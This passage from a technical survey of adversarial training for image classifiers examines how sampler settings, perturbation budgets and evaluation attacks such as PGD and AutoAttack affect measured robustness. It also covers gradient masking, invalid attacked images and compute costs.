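In diffusion-based PGD, the cleaning procedure adds noise up to some level K out of T and then removes it. The ratio K/T sets how much noise is added, while the number of denoising steps sets how finely the sampler divides the removal. For example, going to level 100 of 1,000 and denoising in 100 steps adds as much noise as going to level 4 of a shortened 40-level schedule and denoising in four steps.

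Xue and colleagues recommend K between 0.1T and 0.3T. On the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise at 0.1T has a standard deviation of about 41 levels and the image keeps 95% of its contrast. At 0.3T the standard deviation is about 99 levels and the image keeps 63%. A perturbation of up to 16 levels is well below both, so the denoiser will tend to remove anything that doesn't look like part of a natural picture. A larger K should therefore force the attack to change larger and more natural-looking features, and the denoiser should also change more of the image.

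Xue and colleagues describe a large K as editing the sample more and a small K as preserving more of it. They give no figures for attack success at each K, and memory limits how many denoising steps the attack can differentiate through. Their main experiments used three steps of a 50-step schedule (0.06T), which is below their recommended range. The style-based and physical attacks used two steps of a ten-step schedule (0.2T). These attacks had no norm bound, and a stronger clean-up was useful for them.

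The cleaned image is the one that breaks the norm bound, and a larger K should move it further outside because it rewrites more of the image. The effect of step count doesn't carry over between methods, since fewer steps gave larger perturbations in AdvAD. None of these experiments included training a classifier on the resulting images.

### Guided steps and guidance strength

Guidance strength and the number of denoising steps guided have similar effects. In ScoreAdv, as in AdvDiff, the guidance's push on the sample at each step also scales with the variance of that step's noise, which is very small near the end of denoising, where the guidance acts. In the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the last 100 of 1,000 steps contain about 1% of the total variance. If the gradient kept a constant size, doubling the guidance strength would double the total push, but guiding the last 200 steps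 instead of the last 100 would nearly quadruple it.

Huang and Tang varied the number of guided steps and the guidance strength in attacks on a ResNet-50, and measured attack success and FID. Increasing either setting raised the success rate, but too much of either made the images worse. They also varied how many times the method revises its starting noise and generates the image again. A few rounds were enough for a high success rate, and too many distorted the image. They settled on three rounds and a guidance strength of 0.3. The strength of the revision to the starting noise mattered less, since it has no effect until the second round.

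In the earlier comparison of AdvDiff with distribution-preserving control, guidance fooled the classifier almost every time over a range of strengths without worsening FID. This suggests that fooling the classifier does not always reduce image quality. However, neither the fooling rate nor FID measures whether an image still shows the right class.

Deliberate Practice also did best at moderate guidance strength, though only in ordinary accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues report robustness results for class-separating guidance, but these don't show how the gain depends on guidance strength.

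### Image quality

Generated images that are closer to the real distribution seem to make better training data for robust classifiers. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model and beat the previous record by 4.6 points, although they also changed other parts of the recipe. The scaling law of Bartoldson and colleagues, which takes FID into account, also supports this.

More denoising steps don't necessarily produce this quality. The newer model needed 20 steps per image, while the original sampler of Ho and colleagues takes 1,000. Ouyang and colleagues compared fast and slow samplers and found robust accuracies within a point of each other for every number of unsteered images. The choice of model therefore looks more important than a long sampling run for supplying training data. FID is also a poor guide to how useful steered images are, at least for ordinary accuracy, as the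 entropy-steered images showed.

### The training budget ε

A larger ε makes every training example harder, and the classifier pays for robustness with ordinary accuracy. A small model shows why. Suppose two classes differ by a shift of ±4 levels in each of 3,072 pixel values, hidden under independent noise of 100 levels. No single value is informative, but a classifier that adds them all up is right 98.7% of the time. An attack can cancel the shift a little in every value at once:

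| Attack budget (levels) | Shift that remains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 98.7% |
| 2 | 2 | 87% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
| 8 | −4 | 1.3% |

Now suppose that ten other values carry a strong signal, a shift of 40 levels each under the same noise. A classifier that uses only these ten is right 90% of the time, and 84% under an attack of 8 levels. Adversarial training at ε = 8 should therefore make the classifier keep these few strong signals and drop the thousands of weak ones, because signals weaker than ε become useless or misleading under attack. Robust accuracy then rises from near zero to 84%, while ordinary accuracy falls from about 99% to 90%.

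Real networks show the same trade-off. In the first table of this section, training with ten-step PGD at 8/255 instead of no attack lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 20 to 21 on CIFAR-100. It raised robust accuracy by about 46 points on CIFAR-10 but only 22 to 24 on CIFAR-100. The trade-off was worse on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset, probably because many pairs of its 100 classes differ only in weak signals.

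Between those two extremes, robust accuracy in the PGD runs of Lee and colleagues fell from 83% at 2/255 to 52% at 8/255. These figures don't show how much of the drop comes from the stronger attack and how much from the harder learning problem. Separating the two effects would require training networks at several budgets and testing each network at all of them. The papers on ATENT and probabilistic adversarial training don't include that experiment. ATENT's training budget is also somewhat uncertain, because the clipping radius printed for CIFAR-10 is 0.0031, about a tenth of the 8/255 used in the tests. This is probably a misplaced digit, since the radius printed for MNIST matches the test budget.

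In the ℓ∞ norm, ε is too large once it reaches half the pixel range, because an attack can then turn every image into the same uniform grey and no classifier can beat guessing. On ten balanced classes, robust accuracy can't exceed 10%, and the best the network can do in training is to give every class a probability of one tenth. If it learned only from these adversarial examples, it would lose its ordinary accuracy too.

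On photographs the trouble starts long before that, as the hard examples in the previous section showed, and how soon depends on the data. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, so a dark pixel stays darker than a light one even after a change of 0.3. At that budget, nearly ten times the CIFAR-10 one, Jagatap and colleagues list a PGD-trained network with 96.01% robust accuracy and 99.36% accuracy on unaltered digits. The same ε on CIFAR-10 would allow changes of 76 levels, enough to hide most of what a small photograph shows.

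### The size of the test perturbation

The perturbation budget used in testing can change which method is most robust. Grathwohl and colleagues compared their joint energy-based model with an earlier energy-based model by Du and Mordatch, which classifies only 49.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The earlier model does worse than almost any other at small ℓ∞ budgets, but its accuracy falls slowly as the budget grows. It was more robust than the joint energy-based model above a budget of about 12/255, and it also beat an adversarially trained baseline above about 18/255. A comparison at 8/255 alone would miss this change in ranking, though few people would choose a classifier that gets about half of unaltered images wrong.

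Tests with random noise follow the same pattern. The next table shows how far probabilistic adversarial training led PGD training, in points of probabilistic robustness, as Zhang and colleagues increased the noise scale.

| Dataset and network | Scale 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.5 | +3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
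| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | +1.5 | +3.3 | +7.1 | +12.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | +0.2 | +1.6 | +3.3 | +8.1 |

At a scale of 0.1, both methods resist about 90% of the noise or more, so there is little room for a difference. The lead appears only when the noise is strong enough to break the PGD-trained network. One-step training looks worse as the noise grows. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, its probabilistic robustness fell from 79.79% to 21.04%, about the same as a network with no adversarial training (20.85%).

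The last table collects the settings. "Strong" means large differences in several settings, and "weak" means small, confounded or indirect evidence.

| Setting | Effect on the samples | Effect on robustness | Evidence on robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack steps in training, one to ten | Search follows the curve of the loss | From about 0% to 22–47% under PGD | Strong |
| Langevin steps in training | Closer to low energy; steadier joint training | Unknown | None |
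| Langevin steps before classification | Input moves towards more probable images | Rises from 0 to 1 to 10 steps | Weak: one model, 300 images |
| Langevin noise scale | More spread, less harm per unit of distance | No gain at very high noise; 13 points less ordinary accuracy | Weak: two runs that may differ in step size |
| Noise level and denoising steps inside PGD | More natural changes, more rewriting | Unknown | None |
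| Guided steps and guidance strength | Higher attack success, then worse images | At most 0.7 points from class-separating guidance | Weak: strength not varied |
| Quality of generated training images | Closer to the real distribution | Up to 4.6 points from a newer diffusion model | Moderate: other changes too |
| Training budget ε | Larger perturbations, fewer usable features | More robustness, less ordinary accuracy | Strong for 0 against 8/255, weak in between |
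| Test perturbation size | Stronger attacks or noise | Lowers scores and can reverse rankings | Strong |

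## Is the measured robustness real, and what does it cost?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, and a weak attack can leave it far too high. It is also valid only if every attacked image still belongs to its labelled class. Both problems affect the sampling methods' scores, as does the amount of computation used.

### Gradient masking

PGD relies on the classifier's gradients. If those gradients are zero, random or misleading, the attack fails even though harmful perturbations exist inside the ball, a problem called gradient masking.

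Large logits alone can make PGD fail. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 10 higher. The other class then has a probability of about 0.00005, and the loss gradient is proportional to that probability. If we multiply both logits by 20, the gap becomes 200 and the probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero too, so PGD never moves from its starting point. But the classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so the same adversarial examples fool it.

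Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this effect in a published CIFAR-10 network. The network classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly, and 79.67% under a PGD-type attack using the usual cross-entropy loss. Its accuracy fell to 41.16% under a similar attack whose loss does not depend on the scale of the logits.

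*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists other causes: operations without a usable gradient, randomness, and repeated passes through a network, which can make gradients vanish or explode. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on such effects.

Feature scattering is a clear example of a misleading score. Dong and colleagues measured its accuracy at 70.85% under 20-step PGD, but only 37.40% under all six attacks combined. For each test image, the most damaging attack picked 200 images from other classes and took 50 steps towards the internal features of each one, without using the classification loss. Croce and Hein independently tested the same network with different attacks and measured 36.64%, within one percentage point of the 37.40% result.

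### What AutoAttack does

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that tend to fail on different networks. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, which starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls
- the same search with a scale-free loss, run towards each of nine wrong classes
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label
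- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients

In its simplest form, the scale-free loss is minus the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit, divided by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Logits of 12, 10 and 4, with the correct class first, give −2/8 = −0.25. Multiplying all three by 20 gives −40/160, which is also −0.25, so large logits no longer make the gradient vanish.

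AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 published classifiers without test-time randomness, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack still misses some adversarial examples. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces some failures of PGD to its objective. For example, one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 30% and the best rival with 20%, so the label is still right although the loss is 1.20. Another leaves the correct class with 35% and a rival with 57%, which fools the classifier at a loss of only 1.06. PGD selects the first perturbation because its loss is higher, and a sampler that draws from exp(L/λ) gives it more probability for the same reason. When Liu and colleagues replaced AutoAttack's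 PGD variants with their own attack, the success rate on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 rose by 0.41 points on average.

### Classifiers that are random at test time

If a classifier adds noise when it makes a prediction, every gradient comes from a different draw of that noise. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 1 and the noise in it has a standard deviation of 5. A single draw has the right sign 58% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. The average of 25 independent draws has the right sign 84% of the time. Attacks on random defences therefore replace the gradient at each attack step with

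(1/T) · Σ ∇L(θ, x′, y; zₜ),

where z₁ to z_T are separate draws of the classifier's noise. AutoAttack uses T = 20 for such defences.

Changing the attack can reverse a result. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, tested a defence that adds noise to a network's weights, using 100 ImageNet classes and a budget of 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the noise raised robust accuracy from 50.94% to 60.60%. When the attack averaged gradients over 25 draws of the noise, the noisy network scored 44.50%, worse than the network without noise.

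That defence had passed a popular checklist of five warning signs from the 2018 paper: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, attacks without access to the network beat attacks with access, unlimited perturbations don't always succeed, random search finds adversarial examples, and a larger budget doesn't help the attacker. Any of these signs is a reason to distrust a score, but Popovic and colleagues showed that their absence proves little.

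The Langevin steps that Grathwohl and colleagues ran before classification make the prediction both random and iterative, two of the causes listed in the textbook. Their own attacks allowed for this, but AutoAttack found far less robustness at 8/255:

| Langevin steps before classification | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8% | 6.36% |
| 1 | 41.8% | 8.15% |
| 10 | 47.6% | 9.92% |

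The apparent benefit of ten Langevin steps shrank from 27.8 points to 3.6. Even 3.6 may be an overestimate, because Croce and Hein made their adversarial images against the version with no steps and reused them on the other two. Attacking those two directly could be more effective.

### How well were the sampling methods tested?

Most sampling methods use randomness only during training, so their classifiers are deterministic at test time and attackers don't need to average gradients. The strength of the attack still varies a lot between papers.

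| Method | Bound in training | Attack behind the main robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial distributional training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | Worst of six gradient attacks |
| ATENT | Distance penalty (ℓ2) or clipping (ℓ∞) | PGD |
| Constrained method of Robey and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | PGD, 20 attack steps |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | Distance penalty, no fixed budget | Random noise; PGD, 20 attack steps |
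| Joint energy adversarial training | ℓ∞ | PGD, 20 attack steps |
| Energy-based joint distribution adversarial training | ℓ∞, 8/255 (stated) | AutoAttack |
| Dual adversarial training | ℓ2, 0.5 | AutoAttack |
| Training on AdvDiff pictures (MNIST) | None | PGD and AdvDiff |
| PGD on diffusion-generated images | ℓ∞, 8/255 | AutoAttack |

Dong and colleagues didn't use AutoAttack, but their evaluation is fairly convincing. They also ran transfer attacks and an attack that estimates gradients only from the classifier's outputs. Both reduced accuracy less than direct attacks did, as expected when gradients are informative. Under the strongest setting of the output-only attack, training with per-image Gaussians scored 56.27% and PGD training 54.37%, about the same lead as in the main test. When both methods used the TRADES loss, the per-image Gaussians led by 1.3 to 1.6 points under all six attacks.

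Scores measured with PGD are harder to compare. Liu and colleagues attacked two networks of the same design, one trained with PGD and one with MART. The MART network led by 8.1 points under 500 steps of PGD (51.53% accuracy against 43.45%), but by only 3.6 under AutoAttack (44.90% against 41.30%). That 4.5-point change is much larger than ATENT's 0.4-point gain over PGD training and most of the gaps between Robey and colleagues' method and its baselines, so AutoAttack could easily change those rankings in either direction.

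Energy-based joint distribution adversarial training needs a closer look because its lead is so large. In their supplement, Jiang and colleagues check the JEM++ version for three signs of masking. Accuracy falls as the budget grows, it is lower after 50 attack steps (64.32%) than after one (68.43%), and averaging gradients barely strengthens PGD. The third check reveals little if the network is deterministic at test time, because the averaged gradients are then identical. The transfer test left only about 39% of images correctly classified, which would be a warning sign at 8/255, but the supplement doesn't state the test's budget.

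FAB failed completely on this network. It also did poorly on the original joint energy-based model, where it left 66.48% of images correctly classified, compared with 7.19% for the cross-entropy attack. FAB may be unsuited to this family of networks, in which case its failure isn't evidence of masking. But the failure still leaves AutoAttack with only three working attacks here.

The second attack may also be weaker than the one in standard AutoAttack. The supplement labels it APGD-DLR, Croce and Hein's name for the untargeted version, but standard AutoAttack uses the targeted version, which tries nine wrong classes. Croce and Hein ran both against 24 CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255, and the targeted version reduced accuracy further on every one, by a median of 2.8 points. The three largest differences, about 12 points each, were for feature scattering and two other defences that also scored far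 lower under AutoAttack than in their own papers. If the label is accurate, a standard run would probably bring accuracy below the 65.29% measured under this attack. A typical drop would keep the network well ahead of the best baseline's 55.52%, but a 12-point drop would put it behind.

The norm bound used in training also affects measured robustness, as the low ℓ∞ scores of probabilistic adversarial training showed. When a method is tested under a norm it wasn't trained for, the comparison is fairest if the other method wasn't trained for that norm either, as in the ℓ2 test of feature alignment.

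### Does the attacked image still show its class?

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four named the right class, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

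If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. This is close to the plateau near 90% that the scaling law predicts, and Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that invalid images explain the limit. Invalid images probably explain much of it. A classifier that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.7%, so invalid images account for about seven of the ten missing points. Human accuracy may be so close to the predicted plateau partly by luck, since the human figure comes from three people on the research team and the plateau from a long extrapolation.

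Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. This correction is biased in the network's favor, because nobody checked the images it got right. Some of those may also be invalid, and the network may have matched their labels by chance.

Invalid images may become more common as classifiers improve. Earlier work cited by Bartoldson and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks fool people more easily. The gradients of these networks tend to change features that people also use. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that attacks during training also create invalid images. A norm bound therefore doesn't guarantee that an image still matches its label, and an unbounded sampler provides even less assurance.

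The counterfactual study by Yeats and colleagues found a related conflict under the ℓ2 norm. For each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, they generated 20 nearby counterfactual images, two for each class, and measured their distances from the original. As the training budget grew, robust classifiers increasingly misclassified the unaltered pictures that had close counterfactuals. Distance accounted for up to 39% of the variation in the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10 and up to 24% on SVHN.

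On SVHN, adversarial training collapsed at budgets of 0.5 and above. Many counterfactuals of a different class lay at a distance of about 1 from their originals. When two images are that far apart, the balls of radius 0.5 around them touch at the midpoint, so training assigns that point two different labels. Yeats and colleagues offer this conflict only as a hypothesis for the collapse, and their generator sometimes failed on SVHN, so some of the measured distances may be wrong.

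### Computation per training image

Bartoldson and colleagues measure compute in forward passes through the classifier. An ordinary training step takes the equivalent of about three, one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass. An attack step takes two, because it needs the gradient for the image but not for the weights. A training step with their full recipe, which uses ten attack steps and the TRADES loss, takes 27, or nine times as many as an ordinary step.

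The same counting gives rough costs for the samplers. The last two rows describe attacks that nobody has used for training at scale.

| Method | Gradients per image | Forward passes, including the training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0 | 3 |
| PGD, 7 attack steps | 7 | 17 |
| Distributional training with a generator | 2 | 7, plus the generator |
| Distributional training, 5 samples over 7 steps | 35 | 73 |
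| ATENT on CIFAR-10, 10 Langevin steps | 10 | at least 23 |
| Probabilistic adversarial training, 100 Langevin steps | 100 | 203 |
| AdvAD, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 2,003 |
| Diffusion-based PGD, 10 attack steps | 10 | 23, plus passes both ways through 30 denoising steps |

Measured times for distributional training agree with these estimates. Dong and colleagues report that per-image Gaussians took nearly five times as long per epoch as PGD training, while both generator versions were nearly twice as fast as PGD. The generators lost less than a point of robust accuracy, so they offer the best trade-off between training time and robustness among the samplers in the table.

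Using the Gaussians takes five times as much computation, which is harder to justify if generated images are available. Wu and colleagues trained their larger vision transformer on five times as many samples and gained 2.8 points, while the Gaussians gained 0.8 over a well-tuned baseline. The two results come from different architectures and attacks, and the comparison applies only when the extra images are available.

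Generating those images also takes compute. At 20 denoising steps each, 50 million images take a billion steps, but they only have to be generated once, and other groups can reuse them. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that scaling this recipe up to reach the plateau would take 10³⁰ operations, which would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs.

Testing can also take a lot of compute. For one large ImageNet network, AutoAttack took 111.92 hours on a single GPU, while the attack by Liu and colleagues took 3.12 hours and was nearly as strong. If a classifier is random at test time, averaging over 20 draws multiplies the compute for each gradient attack step by 20, and differentiating through ten Langevin steps multiplies it by at least another ten.
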